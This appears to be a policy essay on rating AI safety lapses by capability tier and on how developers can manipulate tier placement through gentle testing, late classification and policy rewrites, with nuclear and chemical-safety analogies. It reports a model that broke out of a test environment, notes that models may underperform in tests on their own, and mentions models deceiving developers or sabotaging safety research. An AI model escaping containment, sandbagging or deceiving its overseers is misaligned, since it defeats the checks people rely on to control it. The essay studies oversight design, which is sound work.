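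New tests of the internal model should be possible. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it, which suggests that the weights still exist. An evaluator could test a single agent and then a group of agents that can communicate, to find out how much of the danger came from cooperation. The model has already broken out of one test environment, so these tests would need much better isolation than OpenAI had in July.

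### A warning band below the threshold

An overseer could give a higher rating to models in a band just below the threshold. If the band is one standard deviation wide and models in it count as upper-tier, a model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold has a 16 percent chance of being rated too low, down from 50 percent. However, a model one standard deviation below the threshold is now overrated half the time, up from 16 percent. The jump in rating is also as large as before and only moves to a lower level of capability.

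Giving the band its own value makes the jump smaller. If the lower tier has a value of 1 and the upper tier 10, the band's value would be about 3.2, so the value would rise about threefold at each of two lines instead of tenfold at one. But people could then dispute both lines, and the overseer would need test scores precise enough to identify which models are in the band.

OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at Sol's level or above already works like such a band, but it applies to safeguards rather than ratings. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A band that affects only ratings would require far fewer resources, so an overseer could make it wider.

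### Weighting by probability

Another remedy is to rate the lapse by multiplying each tier's value by the chance that the model belongs there, then adding the results. In the August row of the Astra table, a 40 percent chance of the upper tier gave 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The rating then rises gradually as evidence accumulates. If the overseer knows nothing else about a model, a score half a standard deviation below the line means a 31 percent chance of the upper tier and a rating of 3.8. A score half a standard deviation above the line means a 69 percent chance and a rating of 7.2, which is about twice the first rating instead of ten times.

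Inspectors have to weight the harm itself rather than the level number. If each level stands for a tenfold increase in harm, adding 40 percent of a level multiplies the harm by only 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.5, which underrates the lapse by almost half.

This remedy deals only with errors in assigning models to tiers. More precise tests make the jump larger again, because they leave less doubt about which side of the line a model is on. With tests twice as precise, the same two scores would give ratings of 2.4 and 8.6. With perfect tests, the full tenfold step would return, even between two nearly equal models. Only narrower tiers or a continuous measure of danger can remove that step.

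The probability that the model belongs in the upper tier is harder to settle in practice. A developer can argue over whether it should be 20 or 40 percent, much as it could argue over the size of the harm, and an inspector has no table to look it up in. A few standard values, rough but known to everyone in advance, would limit the bargaining. For example, an overseer could use 10 percent when most tests point to the lower tier, 40 percent when the developer cannot rule out the upper tier, and 90 percent when most evidence supports the upper tier.

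The overseer still has to turn the result into a response, and responses come in steps, such as ordering a developer to stop or not. If the inspector multiplies the weighted value by the length of the lapse and the loss of protection, and converts only the final product to a rating, the jumps occur only at that conversion, as in the NRC's system. A small difference in capability may still move a finding across a boundary, but only if the estimated risk was already close to it.

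### Letting the tier move the rating only one step

A simpler rule is that crossing a threshold can change a rating by at most one level. This limits the effect of placing a model in the wrong tier, and nobody has to estimate a probability. If a long outage is rated minor for a low-tier model and serious for a middle-tier one, the rule would lower the second rating to moderate.

A one-level limit would make ratings less accurate for models that the developer has placed correctly. In the worked example's invented numbers, the middle-tier model was 100 times as dangerous as the low-tier one, which is a difference of two levels on a scale with tenfold levels. The limit would therefore underrate every middle-tier lapse by a factor of ten. An overseer could reduce this error by applying the limit only to models within one standard deviation of the line, where misplacement is common. Models farther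 from the line would get the full difference.

### Provisional ratings and new tests

When a retest is possible, an overseer can rate the lapse provisionally and revise the rating after the retest. Under its current manual, the NRC already issues preliminary ratings for its more serious findings, and the operator can respond at a public conference or in writing. If the operator doesn't provide enough new information within a reasonable time, a panel decides the rating using the best information available. The operator can appeal against the final rating.

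Under the procedure in force in 2006, if late evidence changed the significance of a past finding, the NRC would tell the operator in writing and adjust the rest of its planned response. If the response was already over, staff would apply what they had learned to later ratings. The NRC wanted preliminary ratings to show which missing information might change the result. In an AI case, that information would often come from a particular test of the model.

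The NRC aims to issue a final rating within 255 days of identifying a finding. That is too slow for AI, because a developer could replace a model before a lapse involving it had a final rating. OpenAI went from its first High model for cyberattack to its first Critical one in about seven months. A limit of one or two months seems realistic, at least when the developer is already testing the model for its own purposes, since OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's level. If the deadline passes without a result, the overseer could make the weighted rating final.

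OpenAI's newer procedures might supply some of the tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An overseer with access to those reviews would have evidence about a model well before its release, and about models the company never meant to release. But the reviews cover whether the model's safeguards are adequate, so the overseer would need the capability results separately.

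Many findings need no retest because the rating would be the same in either tier. The NRC similarly treats a rating as final once its panel decides that a finding is Green. In the matrix for AI lapses, with the extra row for very short ones, a lapse of less than 0.1 equivalent days is minor on every model, and one of more than 10 is serious in both the middle and top tiers. An inspector unsure which of those two tiers a model belongs in would have to find out only for lapses between 0.1 and 10 equivalent days, such as the ten-day outage with 5.8.

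## How the tier can be manipulated

Test errors can put a model in too high or too low a tier, but a developer's interests usually favour the lower one. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack in February 2026, it delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and limited the riskiest security uses to vetted professionals, Fortune (2026) reported. If overseers rated lapses by tier, a high classification would also make every later finding about the model more serious. This would strengthen the developer's incentive to understate the tier, making it harder to satisfy the fourth premise, that the developer or evaluator assigns the tier accurately and honestly.

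The developer also controls most of the process. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a level based on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. A developer's staff can arrive at a low tier without lying if they choose a cheaper test, wait for more evidence or take the narrower reading of a rule, and they may have a respectable reason each time. An overseer therefore needs signs of manipulation that don't depend on proving bad faith.

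### Clustering below a threshold

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms just below this threshold than just above it. They estimated that the extra rules cost a firm about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour, so a fairly modest cost was enough to change how firms behaved.

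A firm can stay below a 50-employee threshold by hiring fewer people or by reporting fewer than it has. A developer can similarly keep a model in a lower tier by limiting what it can do or by testing it less thoroughly. Leaving virology papers out of the training data may make the model less dangerous, and an overseer should welcome that, but less thorough testing leaves the model as dangerous as before.

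Clustering would be hard to detect among AI models. The French researchers could count firms across a whole country, whereas a frontier developer may release only a handful of models a year. An overseer will therefore usually have to look at how the developer classified each model.

### Testing too gently

Weak elicitation is the easiest form of manipulation to pass off as an honest attempt to save time and computing power. The number of attempts alone can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass 81 percent of the time under that rule, but 34 percent of the time with four trials and 10 percent with one.

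Refusals can also lower a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30 percent of the questions in one biology test. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it decides a model's level. If another developer counted them as failures, a model that could answer every question but refused or limited its answers at the same rate would score 70 percent.

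A developer can also repeat a test and report only the result it likes. For a model half a standard deviation above a tier threshold, running three independent tests instead of one raises the chance of at least one score below the threshold from 31 to 67 percent.

A model's tier is harder to check when it depends on several tests. OpenAI treats strong results on all three of its cyberattack benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for High. It kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model wasn't consistent enough. That model scored 87 percent on the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, and OpenAI describes this as comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex's 90 percent. OpenAI gives no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether the three-point difference decided the tier.

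One sign of weak elicitation is that customers get more out of the model than the testers did. An inspector can compare the time, tools and number of attempts allowed in testing with those in ordinary heavy use. Irregular, for example, gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and made it continue when it gave up. Only seven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared include a commitment on elicitation, so a weak test might not violate the other five companies' policies. A model may also underperform in tests of its own accord, so a suspiciously low score doesn't prove that the developer held back.

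### Classifying late

The longer a model stays in the lower tier, the longer its developer can put off the cost of safeguards and the longer the model's lapses receive lower ratings. OpenAI's framework requires tests before a release, but during development it requires them only if the company's own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for more research before deciding, and it sets no deadline.

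A delay in classifying a model can be reasonable, as when OpenAI restricted work on Astra while it settled the model's level. An inspector should be more suspicious if test results crossed the developer's warning level months before anyone made a decision and nothing changed while staff gathered more evidence. The inspector can easily check the dates if the developer has to record them. If the overseer then rates lapses by what the model could do at the time, a late classification doesn't lower the final rating.

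### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also accept the tier but dispute what it requires, as OpenAI did in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own published frameworks.

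OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyberattack capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

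The framework's text mostly supports the critics. Its table lists the risk in one column and the safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at High, with no further condition. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, which explains why the safeguards are required. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, but an employee checking which safeguards were required would have found no exception.

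OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model belonged there. For long-range autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had this capability, while admitting that it had no robust test and used substitutes. Yet the system card describes the model's performance in simulated attacks as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours. Neither result shows that the model met OpenAI's definition, but if OpenAI had needed to rule out long-range autonomy, it would have found that much harder.

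An inspector would have put the model at High on either reading. The dispute was over whether there was any lapse to rate, so a narrower reading of the duty would have removed the finding. One sign of manipulation is a clarification published with the release it excuses. An overseer could apply the framework as it stood the day before the release and read unclear terms against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. That would encourage clear drafting, but it might also encourage developers to promise less.

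The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By September, OpenAI was saying that a model like Astra posed a danger of unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release. This brought OpenAI closer to the critics' concern, though it was talking about a model at the Critical tier.

### Rewriting the policy

Developers can also change the policy itself. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

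Anthropic's rewrite of its policy shows how much discretion a developer has. The same test result could have obliged Anthropic to stop work in January but not in March, so a failure to pause would have been a lapse under the old policy but perhaps not under the new one. This isn't evidence that Anthropic was gaming a rating, since no regulator was rating its lapses by tier and it published the new policy.

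OpenAI's framework already provides for a similar change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must announce the reduction, judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The model would keep its tier, but fewer failures would count as lapses. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

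An inspector should check whether a threshold or duty changed soon after the developer saw results that would have triggered it. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Inspectors can also rate each lapse by the definitions in force when it began, or by the overseer's own table, so that a developer's later changes to its definitions don't affect open findings.

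### Splitting a product into versions

Under OpenAI's framework, a model adapted from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly. Without this rule, the company would have to repeat its tests for every minor variant. But a developer could reach a much stronger model through a series of updates that each look minor. Six updates that each raised the success rate on hacking tasks by 10 percent would together raise it by 77 percent. An inspector can catch this by comparing the current version with the last one that went through the full tests.

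A developer could also divide abilities between products. One might find software flaws and another might write code to exploit them. OpenAI's High level covers models that automate both steps for flaws that matter in practice, so each product might fall below that level on its own, even though a customer with access to both could automate both steps.

Chemical safety law has a rule for a similar problem. The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012) puts its strictest duties on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. A site reaches this upper tier with 25 tonnes of chlorine or 200 tonnes of ammonia. To stop an operator from keeping just under the limit for each of several substances, the directive has a *summation rule*. The operator divides the amount of each substance by its limit and adds up the fractions for substances that pose the same kind of hazard. A site with 15 tonnes of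 chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia gets

15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1.

A site with a total of 1 or more is in the upper tier, so this site is included even though it is well below both limits. Dividing the stock between tanks doesn't lower the total, because the directive counts everything the operator holds on the site.

Two versions with the same ability may be no more dangerous together than one, while two with complementary abilities could be much more dangerous than their separate scores suggest, so AI abilities can't be added up like tonnes of chlorine. An overseer could still add the scores to decide when to test versions together. If one version reached 70 percent of the pass mark for finding flaws and another reached 60 percent of the pass mark for exploiting them, the total of 130 percent would trigger a joint test, and its result would set the tier for both.

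### Risky work just below the line

In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, which it expected later models to cross soon. Nothing suggests that OpenAI rated the model below High to avoid a duty. But a model just below the threshold is attractive for hazardous work, such as long runs by unmonitored agents, because the developer gets nearly all the ability of a High model with fewer duties and lower ratings for oversight findings.

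Moving risky work to a weaker model is normally a good idea, but it achieves little when the two models are almost equal. In the earlier example of two models on either side of a threshold, moving the work from the stronger model to the weaker one would cut the real danger by 2 percent and the rating by 90 percent. The sign of manipulation is a shift of the riskiest work to the model just below the threshold soon after a stricter duty takes effect above it.

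### The penalty for candour

A tier-based rating can also penalize developers that don't manipulate the tier. Suppose two developers have identical models, each with a 20 percent chance of belonging in the top tier and an 80 percent chance of belonging in the middle tier, and a lapse does ten times as much harm in the top tier. One developer puts its model in the top tier as a precaution, and the other waits for proof. If the same lapse occurs at both, the first developer gets a rating of 10 and the second gets 1, although the expected harm is 2.8 in both cases.

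The candid developer has also promised more safeguards, so there are more that can fail. This matters less if the inspector takes into account the safeguards that kept working. With the worked example's values of *r*, a monitor outage would score 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 at the candid developer and 1 × 0.58 = 0.58 at the other developer. But an inspector who can't verify the other safeguards has to rate the outage by tier, which again penalizes the candid developer.

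The overseer can remove the penalty by giving credit for precautionary classification, which in this case means rating the candid developer's lapse at 2.8 instead of 10. That still leaves the other developer with a rating of 1 unless someone retests its model. Suppose the overseer retests a share *d* of the models that developers leave in the middle tier, and gives a lapse a rating of *X* if the model turns out to be top-tier. The expected rating for the developer that waits is

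1 + 0.2 × *d* × (*X* − 1),

which equals 2.8 when *X* = 1 + 9/*d*. If the overseer retests every model, *X* is 10, the ordinary top-tier rating. If it retests half of them, *X* has to be 19, and if it retests one in ten, 91. A rating of 91 would no longer describe how serious the lapse was. Any extra penalty should therefore go into a separate finding for misclassification, and it is better to retest often than to rely on huge penalties.

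### Who should place the model

Having an independent evaluator assign the tier is the most direct remedy for weak elicitation and late classification. The evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, enough computing power to test it thoroughly, and the right to start without an invitation. The overseer should also choose and pay the evaluator, since a developer could otherwise hire whoever tests most gently. OpenAI's current framework provides for outside tests only when the company thinks they are warranted and they are "available and feasible".

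An independent evaluator won't always choose a higher tier than the developer does. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, so an evaluator that relied on this test might have placed the model lower than OpenAI did. The overseer could then use the evaluator's tier for ratings while the developer kept the stronger safeguards it had chosen, so the developer's caution would not count against it.

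Setting a minimum rating that applies at every tier limits what a developer can gain from having its model placed in a low tier. If a lapse would be rated serious on a top-tier model and minor on a low-tier one, a minimum of moderate reduces the drop from two levels to one. But a minimum for every lapse would overrate failures on models that can't do serious harm. It makes more sense for lapses that weaken the evidence for the tier, such as missing test records, deleted logs or misleading answers to an evaluator. These matter even when the model seems weak, because the inspector's belief that it is weak depends on that evidence.

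If untested models count as top-tier by default, a test result can only lower the rating of a lapse or leave it unchanged. This encourages developers to test, but also to test badly, so the default works only if someone checks the quality of the tests. A short screening test should be enough to exempt small models that are obviously harmless.

### When the lapse is a skipped test

If the lapse is a failure to test the model, the inspector has no tier to look up. Suppose a developer's policy requires a cyberattack test before release, but customers use a new model for 60 days without that test. The previous model was in the middle tier, and the inspector thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the new one is top-tier. If it is top-tier, the developer should have added the further safeguards, which in the worked example cut an attempt's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.001.

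People would make 100 × 60/365 = 16.4 attempts in 60 days, and 16.4 × 0.019, or 0.31, more of them would succeed because of the missing safeguards. If each success has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe harm, the added risk is 3.1 in 10,000 if the model is top-tier. Multiplying by the 30 percent chance that it is top-tier gives about 9 in 100,000, which is more than half the risk from the ten-day outage on the middle-tier model.

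The inspector should then order the test, using a saved copy of the model as it was during those 60 days. Until the result arrives, the inspector can rate any other lapse on the model as if the model were top-tier. If the test shows that the model is top-tier, the estimate rises to 3.1 in 10,000. If it is middle-tier, the further safeguards weren't required and the skipped test added no risk. The minimum rating should stay in place even then, because if the inspector dropped it to nothing, developers who skipped tests would escape a rating 70 percent of the time and so have a reason to skip them.

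A dispute in September 2026 came close to this situation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, describes three risk tiers for each of several domains, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had assigned no such tiers to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

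An inspector could fill the gap for cyberattack, because Tier 3 in the newer framework has the same wording as Critical in the older one. But the older framework has no level for loss of control, although it does cover AI self-improvement, so an inspector rating a containment lapse on Astra would have had no published tier in the most relevant domain. Starting from Tier 3 would probably overstate the danger, because that tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade human control without being reliably detected. OpenAI could, however, correct the rating by publishing an assessment.

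### What an overseer could check in 2026

Under SB 53, California can compare what a large developer promised with what it published. The law requires these developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report before releasing a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people who know that a test was weak or that someone delayed a decision. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

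These powers are most effective when a document is missing and least effective when a test is bad. The law doesn't give the state a routine right to run its own evaluation, and the company still sets its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation, even when a company seems to have broken its own rules. Because a company risks a fine for breaking a precise promise, it also has a reason to keep its promises vague.

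The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, demand documents from developers and run its own evaluation of a model if the documents aren't enough. Developers that sign the code of practice must also give the office their frameworks. The office could therefore check a model's tier by repeating the test used to assign it, if it had the staff and computing power to do so well.

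The newest audit arrangements in the United States are voluntary. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor with access to the test records could spot most signs of manipulation. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so an overseer couldn't count on getting those records from a company that wanted to hide manipulation.

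Work on unreleased models is even harder to check. SB 53 already requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to add explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Such monitoring could give inspectors a dated record of what a model did before anyone assigned it a tier.
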